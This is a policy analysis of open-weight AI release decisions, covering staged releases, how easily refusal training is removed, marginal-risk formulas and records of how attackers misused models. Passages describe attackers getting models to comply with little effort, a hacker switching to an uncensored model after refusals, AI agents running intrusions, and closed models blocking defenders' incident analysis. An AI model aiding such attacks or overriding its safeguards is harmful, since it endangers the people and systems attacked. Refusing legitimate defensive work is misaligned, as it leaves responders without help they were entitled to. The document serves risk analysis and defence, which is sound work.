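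A staged release gives some users access before everyone else. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, 2026, it withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that only trusted partners could use the model at first. Z.ai then widened access and published the weights on August 28.

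Z.ai's own figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), gave the company reason to hesitate over releasing the model's weights. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit them, it scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 but still behind the two closed models. Under DeepSeek's policy, GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 based on CyberGym but L2 based on ExploitBench, so a developer that chooses its own tests has some influence over its tier.

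A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said that Z.ai was, to their knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. The article lists the protections Z.ai had added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy would not include the screening or monitoring.

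During the two-week delay, Z.ai's partners could use the model to look for flaws before criminals had a copy. Z.ai also launched a service that scans software for weaknesses. But large organisations can take much longer than two weeks to fix what such a scan finds. A delay gives the developer a chance to discover that a model is too dangerous to publish. Apart from that, its value depends on how quickly defenders can act.

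### How long built-in protection lasts

The usual safeguard built into a model's weights is training to refuse harmful requests, but people can undo current versions of it in minutes and at little cost, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes unintentionally weakened a model's safety training.

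Developers have had more success filtering dangerous material out of the training data than training models to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can bring out information that a model has learned but refuses to give, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed harmful material from the training data of some models, then tried to restore the dangerous knowledge through hostile fine-tuning. They found that this filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting the attack as protections added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The Institute's researchers consider filtering one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which outsiders get full access to the weights so that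 they can alter the model as an attacker would.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company roughly halved the training text from several biology-related sources, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. A model can still learn a fact from half as many documents, so halving the text on a topic is a much weaker measure than removing it, which helps explain why the two results differ.

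Filtering training data has other limits. Developers have to sort enormous amounts of text, and will keep some dangerous documents and discard some useful ones. Researchers also don't yet know which material produces which ability. This may be a particular problem for cybersecurity, because a model that is good at fixing software has learned much of what it needs to attack it. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool or a collection of documents. Filtering therefore protects more against a novice who depends on the model for knowledge than against an expert who already has the relevant papers.

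The newer research that Tse and colleagues review supports filtering and casts more doubt on the alternatives. Several studies have found that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers patched afterwards. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, has often only hidden that knowledge. Researchers have also found that some methods of testing safeguards make them look more durable than they are.

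One study found that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger. Judging a large model by its refusals can therefore understate the risk of releasing its weights. One promising approach is to train selected abilities into separate parts of a model, which the developer can then leave out of the public version. So far researchers have shown this only in small models.

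### A gate that moves

A weakness of DeepSeek's tiers is that a rival's release can lower a model's tier without making the model any less dangerous. The imagined model scored 70 for cyberattacks, which put it in L2 because the strongest open-weight model scored 60. If Moonshot then released an open-weight model that scored 75, DeepSeek's model would fall to L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

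The least cautious company with a strong model therefore sets the level below which DeepSeek can publish most easily. The L3 boundary also moves, because each better closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic raises the frontier, and models that would have needed a documented safety margin then drop into L2. The closed frontier now includes a model with a Critical cyber rating, so a model could be extremely dangerous and still be below the frontier.

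Özcan and colleagues make a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, which they say rested on "a moving target", with no external oversight.

DeepSeek could reply that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download a stronger one. Even if that is true of one release, many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that developers consider a model's absolute danger as well as the risk it adds.

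OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss was below its High capability threshold. A rival's release could have made the model look less novel, but it couldn't have changed that result. DeepSeek's red lines also set a standard that doesn't depend on rivals' releases, and the company plans to record how much each release adds to the cumulative risk. But DeepSeek applies the red-line analysis only to L2 and L3 models, not to L1 models. It could remove most of the problem by requiring that analysis for every model, whatever its rivals had published.

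The objection that companies judge themselves is harder to answer. All permanent members of DeepSeek's committee come from the company's own teams, including the product team, which presumably wants the release to go ahead. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

Developers have begun to involve outsiders in evaluating their models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results in November. The policy also requires each model card to summarise test results, including external ones, and give the reasons for the release. OpenAI consulted outside experts about its gpt-oss tests and listed which of their recommendations it had rejected. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models'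 alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but the company still decides whether to release the weights. DeepSeek's committee can approve a release even if Concordia publishes a worrying evaluation. The assessors at OpenAI mainly examine matters other than the release of weights. A company that publishes its evidence at least lets others check its judgement, but most open-weight developers have not done this.

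### Proposals for a common standard

Özcan and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on release tiers that apply to everyone. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers might release the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. A common standard would stop the least cautious company from setting the level of caution for the others, provided that company had to follow it.

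Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, a framework developed jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, but only if the risk would remain acceptable without the model's safeguards. For a yellow model, the developer should use a staged release, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer an API while it considers publishing the weights. It should suspend the release of a red model.

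Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for calling an ability dangerous should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because more people can get access to the model and nobody can withdraw it. They would also consider how well society can defend itself. For example, a country can tolerate a more capable biological model if its DNA suppliers screen their orders. Considering defences is sensible but awkward in practice, because a developer releases weights to every country at once.

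Z.ai helped write the framework, which cites the company's own GLM-5.3 release as a good example of staging. Developers using the framework are meant to weigh several factors together, but it sets no score at which a model changes zone, so two companies could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

Companies disagree partly because they imagine different attackers. A model might be of little use to a lone amateur but very useful to a funded laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

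OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss when it specified a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget. Readers can therefore see that they can infer little from the results about a government with a hundred times as much to spend. But amateurs who can't alter a model themselves can download a copy that somebody else has altered, so developers shouldn't assume that amateurs' lack of skill makes a model safe from them.

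A standard also has to account for the limits of testing. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately well-resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

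Anthropic could still restrict Opus 4.6 if something went wrong, but DeepSeek could not do the same after publishing an L3 model. DeepSeek's policy rightly keeps the weights private unless the company can document a safety margin. But if tests can't establish that margin for the most capable models, DeepSeek will have to either keep their weights private or accept weaker evidence than its rule seems to require.

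## How much misuse a restriction can prevent

Withholding a model's weights prevents a crime only if the criminal can't get the same help elsewhere. Some people who would have misused the model will download a different one or get past the safeguards on an API, and others will manage without AI. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what those alternatives already allow.

### The marginal-risk method

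The standard method for assessing marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The method has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, which the paper illustrates with two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
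| 2. Describe the existing risk, without open-weight models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | People used Photoshop and then face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms take images down, but the software runs on ordinary computers |
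| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases; a fine-tuned model can depict a specific person, and non-experts can use it |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Nobody can stop the models spreading, but authorities can act against specialised models and against distribution |
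| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep getting the best tools and will invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. Their judgement about software assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. An analyst today would have to repeat steps four to six.

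A model can look more dangerous than it is if analysts don't compare it with what is already available. A language model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little if the same description is on Wikipedia. The comparison can also reveal risks from closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts not to assume that API access is safe, because people get past API safeguards too.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven earlier studies of misuse against a six-step framework for assessing risk and finds six of them incomplete. It concludes that those six had not shown that open-weight models increased the risk, not that they were wrong.

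The method doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, summarised the six steps for assessing marginal risk three months later. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They would require the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for an open-weight model that surpassed the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for a model well below them.

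Developers' testing of open-weight models falls short of what some researchers recommend. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for testing these models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argued that governments should restrict open models only when they have confident evidence of unacceptable risk. It pointed out that banks can still block suspicious payments and suppliers can still control the ingredients of weapons, whatever a criminal learns from a model. That is still a good argument. The essay also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors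 only negligible advantages, which was more plausible in August 2025 than after the jumps in model capability in April 2026.

### The arithmetic of a restriction

A simple formula shows what determines the effect of withholding a model:

**Attempts denied equivalent capability = N × L × [1 − a − b(1 − h)]**

N is the number of times each month that people would have used the model to attempt misuse, and L is the number of months until an equally capable model appears without restrictions. A fraction *a* of those people find another open-weight model that is just as good, and a fraction *b* turn to an API, which stops a fraction *h* of them.

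Suppose, using invented values, that N is 100, L is 6, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4. Of the 600 attempts, 300 go ahead with another open-weight model, 240 move to an API, and people abandon the other 60. If the API blocks 90% of the attempts that reach it, it stops 216 and lets 24 through. The restriction has then denied equivalent capability to 276 attempts, counting both the 216 blocked and the 60 abandoned.

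If the API stops only half, it blocks 120, and the total falls to 180. The same rule on releasing weights then prevents about a third less misuse because the API is less secure. Release restrictions therefore prevent more misuse when APIs are well secured.

The last two rows below are for a hypothetical rule that covers every leading developer. Under that rule, few people could find another open-weight model, so more would try an API.

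| Situation | a | b | h | Attempts denied, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withholds; APIs stop nobody | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 60 |
| One developer withholds; APIs stop half | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 180 |
| One developer withholds; APIs stop 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 276 |
| All developers withhold; APIs stop half | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 330 |
| All developers withhold; APIs stop 90% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 498 |

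A restriction's success depends more on API security when more developers withhold their models. Better security prevents 96 more misuse attempts when one developer withholds its model, and 168 more when all of them do.

The share *a* can easily be close to 1. When Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, a more capable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was already available, so withholding Ergo would have denied very little to anyone who wanted a general-purpose model. A restriction that applied only in the United States would have the same problem, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

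The formula counts attempts in which the person can't get an equally good model. Some of these may still end in a crime, because someone turned away by an API might succeed with a weaker model or wait until an equal one appears. The formula also counts a teenager's prank and an attack on a power station as one attempt each, and assumes everyone has the same chance of finding an alternative.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes skilled and well-funded attackers from opportunists. The first group can find a substitute for a withheld model by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying API access through an intermediary, or using a foreign release. Opportunists have few of these options. Commey assumes that attackers in each group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the share who have found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt).

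At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 for skilled attackers, 38% have a substitute after six months and 61% after a year. The rate for opportunists is close to zero, so a restriction still keeps the capability from nearly all of them. But it also keeps the capability from defenders who lack money and contacts, such as volunteers who maintain free software. At Commey's rate of 0.70 for defenders, only 30% have a substitute after six months and 50% after a year. At these rates, a restriction holds back defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop. If defenders found substitutes faster than skilled attackers did, it would hold back the attackers more.

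Nobody knows the real rates. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including the time skilled attackers need to find a substitute and the number of attackers who depend on free public release. Researchers have made more progress in measuring L.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on misuse is AISI's first comparison of the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models, published in July 2026. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

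AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a technically minded novice and others requiring an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it, on these tasks. The second used simulated computer networks. In one, a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a company's network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

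The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made little effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do better with them.

Other estimates cover general ability, and they vary more.

| Source of estimate | What it compares | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
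| Epoch AI, 2025, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 39 benchmarks combined | About a year |
| Research cited by Casper and colleagues | General ability | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | A combined index of tests | About 3 months for the leading model |

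The lag seems to have shortened, although these sources used different tests and their figures don't form a single trend.

Even a short lag can leave a large gap in ability when closed models are improving quickly. AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can reliably complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long.

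All these estimates compare release dates, and Commey warns against treating them as the time an attacker needs. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access, but recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. A small gang might wait much longer for a model it could run at a useful speed. A state that stole a closed model's weights wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight release.

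Price also affects how many attempts an attacker can make. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Why the lag differs by field

Open-weight models compare better with closed models on short tasks than on long ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated company network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months earlier. A long attack requires a model to know about security, keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. AISI could not tell which of these abilities the models lacked when they got stuck.

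The gap is also wide for exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2 but did much worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if closed models refuse to write exploits, because developers would then have no exploits from those models to train on.

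In biology the measured gap has been much smaller. Zhang points out that in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. But the best models, open and closed, were all within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. It's hard to tell which model is better when they all score near expert level, so the true lag may have been longer.

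For fake sexual images, hardly any lag remains, so in the formula L is near zero and *a* is near 1. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Withholding the next image model would do little to prevent this crime, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against specialised models and the distribution of images instead.

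The lag in any field can also grow again. AISI cautioned that its July figures were not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models have a new ability, companies with access to them can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. Flaws fixed during the delay stay fixed, so a temporary restriction can permanently prevent some harm. If the companies do nothing, the restriction only delays the attacks by a few months.

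The work takes time because, once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the government bodies and infrastructure operators that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

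DNA suppliers could use the time a restriction gives them to start screening orders for dangerous sequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such screening as a way to make society more resilient, but finds little evidence about how well most measures of this kind work against AI-enabled harm.

Commey also calculates the chance that a head start is long enough. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a model *τ* years before publishing its weights. Defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, and skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate λ. The chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers have either a substitute or the published weights is:

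**μ ÷ (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]**

Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ, meaning protection takes about five months on average, and 0.95 for λ. With those values, a two-week head start, like the one Z.ai gave its partners with GLM-5.3, succeeds 9% of the time. A four-month head start succeeds 50% of the time, and a seven-month head start 63%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first.

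Slow defenders gain much less. If protection takes two years on average and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. A hospital that takes years to replace old software is closer to this case than a large technology company. A government that imposes a delay should therefore also pay for repairs and help small organisations install them.

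Delay can also hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed models. The models' providers blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with their own copy of GLM-5.2, which had been published the month before. Commey suggests that providers could give identified emergency teams special access, which would reduce this problem without the release of more weights.

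AISI's July results suggest that open-weight models still lag behind closed ones. A month earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had argued that open-weight models had caught up and that the time for delay had passed. He also agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that organisations must prepare for attackers with powerful AI. That advice holds even if the gap remains, because a lag of four to seven months is short compared with the time many organisations take to fix their systems.

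### Small increases that add up

Releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some crime by 5% over its previous level. After the tenth, the risk is 63% higher than it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating to a boil.

The result of a marginal-risk assessment therefore depends on what the analyst compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, the situation after the tenth release is 63% worse than the pre-AI baseline and 5% worse than the post-AI baseline.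 The paper also reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, found that several companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI still considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure, and points out that it is usually easier to estimate than total risk.

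A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects the idea of marginal risk altogether as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Few people would excuse that laboratory just because others were equally careless.

An example from the comments on the post has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and if one developer stopped, that chance would fall only to 96%. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points to the risk, even though the three together make a disaster almost certain.

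The usual reply is to keep the method but first set a limit on total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 recommends setting a tolerable level of risk and comparing each increase with it. Tse and colleagues propose that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. Better defences can also offset some of the increase, so ten releases need not leave society 63% worse off.

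This reply deals with the arithmetic, but only if the limit applies to every developer, since people can switch to a rival's model when one developer stops. The objection is therefore a better argument for a common limit than for restraint by one company. Governments and developers would also have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which they have mostly avoided quantifying so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

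## Which AI models misusers have been caught using

Most hackers publicly known to have used AI used closed models, while most AI-made sexual images of children seem to come from open-weight ones. These records are the best available guide to what restricting open-weight releases might change, but they are not a fair sample, because investigators can see misuse of a hosted service much more easily than misuse on a private computer.

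### Logs that attackers left behind

AI coding tools often keep a record of the user's instructions on the user's own machine. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Cisco's threat research group, Talos, learned from such records. Attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

The logs came from machines running Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Gemini (Google's family of models) and Cursor (a code editor that works with several companies' models). Axios describes the models involved as "mostly closed". Talos didn't publish the number of logs or the share from each service, so outsiders can't tell how large that majority is.

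Results varied with the attacker's skill. A French-speaking hacker with moderate programming ability used AI to build software that went through a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54 of them. A Chinese-speaking operator's assistant took more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It found a way to view recordings from other people's surveillance cameras but failed to take over the server. A Brazilian operator, who may have been doing some legitimate security work, had an AI agent try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login.

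The models' safeguards gave little protection. Biasini reports that on every platform in the collection, most of these users got the models to comply without any sophisticated method.

When a model kept refusing, the attacker sometimes just switched to another. A Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to find flaws in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an "uncensored" model, meaning one without trained refusals, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the hacker's AI agent copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users. Biasini names neither model, but the second was probably an altered open-weight one, since providers of closed models rarely sell models without refusals.

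That hacker is the clearest example in these records of someone switching from a guarded model to an unguarded one, but it is only one case. Most of the other misusers had no need to switch because the guarded model helped them.

Talos set out to study cloud-based AI and looked for files that cloud-based tools leave behind. An attacker who ran a downloaded model with other software might have left nothing for Talos to find, and a careful attacker wouldn't have exposed the files. Closed models therefore predominate in the findings partly because of where Talos looked. Still, many criminals in the logs used closed models when they could have downloaded a capable model for free.

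*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that investigators recovered more than 1,000 AI sessions from a machine that an attacker had been using remotely. The attacker used Claude Code for most of the attacks and Codex only a little. Because the sessions record one attacker's choice of tools, they are limited evidence of what other attackers use.

### What Anthropic can count

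Anthropic, a closed-model provider, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, their users applied AI to all 14 types of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, from researching a target to damaging it. The 832 are neither all the accounts Anthropic banned nor a random sample, because it chose the ones whose activity it knew enough about to classify.

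Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they aren't typical. The table gives four of the cyber cases, with some details from Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026).

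| Who used Claude | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state hackers | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe; took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in one month |
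| A lone political activist | Attacked European political parties, using stolen API credentials |

These people used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards against it. Serious crimes evidently didn't require the most capable model on the market. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had caught up with some Opus models in cyber tests by July 2026, so a hacker who lost access to Claude could probably have attempted some of the same work with GLM-5.2. It did worse on long attacks, which may be one reason hackers running long campaigns preferred Claude.

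Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but usually can't see what they do after it bans them. A banned user might give up, open a new account, or download an open-weight model. Misuse falls only if they give up, and Anthropic can't tell from the number of bans how often that happens.

Even the name of the service can mislead investigators about which model a misuser used. According to Otto, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. One of those requests involved surveillance footage of a person being tracked, and the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. An investigator who had found that user's chat history would have attributed the answer to a Chinese model.

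### What Google can see

Google can see a wider range of misuse than Anthropic because it studies malware and investigates break-ins at other companies, in addition to monitoring its own service. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the September edition of a regular report by its threat intelligence group, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three cases. One China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design an automated system for probing networks. Another consulted several models while building software for break-ins. In the third case, attackers who had got into a company's cloud account used an AI coding tool to steal login details on a large scale, and the whole operation took less than six hours from the first break-in.

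Google also found people using AI for propaganda and deception. Iranian operators used it to invent people and draft political messages, and a Russian group used it in software that monitored Telegram channels. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes hackers traced to Iran who used Gemini to make realistic fake pictures to trick their targets. So far, AI has mostly helped influence campaigns translate and write faster, and Google reported seeing no successful use of interactive AI bots in a live campaign.

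Google's November edition covers attacks that AI systems carry out with less human help. Mancini (2026), writing in The Hill, reports that Google found attackers have AI systems that continuously examine software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed, and build an attack on it. This puts more pressure on organisations that are slow to install updates, whether the attackers use open-weight or closed models. Mancini doesn't report which kind they used.

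### Open-weight models in espionage

Google's September report also contains one of the best-documented cases of attackers running an open-weight model themselves. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a China-linked group Google calls UNC6508, which spies on North American universities, medical researchers and military research organisations. Google suspects the group of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into.

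This let the group use its victims' computing power, avoiding one of the main costs of running a large model, and meant that no AI company could monitor its requests. Gizmodo quotes Google's finding that the group was still learning how to set up AI tools, "including using open models locally".

UNC6508 is skilled and has a strong reason to avoid an American company's monitoring, so one would expect it to prefer open weights. A release restriction is also least likely to stop this kind of user, because it could use a model that is already public. Google detected the model on computers that belonged to somebody else, and would probably never have known about it if the group had used its own servers.

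In an earlier case, the attackers used an open-weight model that they didn't run themselves. In June 2025, Google found the Russian state hacking group APT28 using malicious software that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. While stealing documents, the software requested commands from an AI model through Hugging Face's API. Ukraine's computer emergency team identified the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen series. Hugging Face, an American company, could therefore have refused the requests, although APT28 could have moved the same weights to its own server.

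There is more evidence that criminals are interested in open-weight models than that they use them. Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). An analyst of ransomware gangs pointed out that criminals could now build their own tools for phishing and fraud instead of buying them from each other. But Baker also thought that much of the AI-written malware found so far wasn't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

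### AI tools sold to criminals

Some criminals buy a ready-made AI service instead of altering a model. Sellers often advertise these services as private models with no restrictions, but the advertisements are not reliable evidence that a service runs on misused open weights.

Xanthorox is the best example. In May 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cited press reports describing it as a specialised model for cyberattacks that ran on private infrastructure. In February 2026, Google reported that the product relied on commercial APIs. The models behind it included Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The sellers had been at least partly reselling access to closed models.

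The seller of WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, said it was built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name and found that one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used Grok, a closed model from xAI.

Sellers have good reasons to exaggerate, because customers who fear the police will pay more for a private model than for a wrapper around Gemini and can't easily check which one they are getting. Counting advertisements would therefore overestimate the use of open-weight models, while counting banned accounts would underestimate it.

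Criminals also pay for stolen access to closed models, and Mitchell reports that average prices for such accounts have more than doubled this year. That suggests the buyers prefer closed models, even though they could download an open-weight one for free. The reason is probably partly convenience, since a stolen account works immediately and needs no expensive hardware.

### Sexual images

The case against open weights is strongest for AI-generated sexual images of children, which are usually made with modified open-weight generators. Image generators are much smaller than leading language models, and many run on an ordinary gaming computer, so the cost of hardware deters few people.

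The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, investigated one dark-web forum in 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. IWF analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal, and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity said offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect them.

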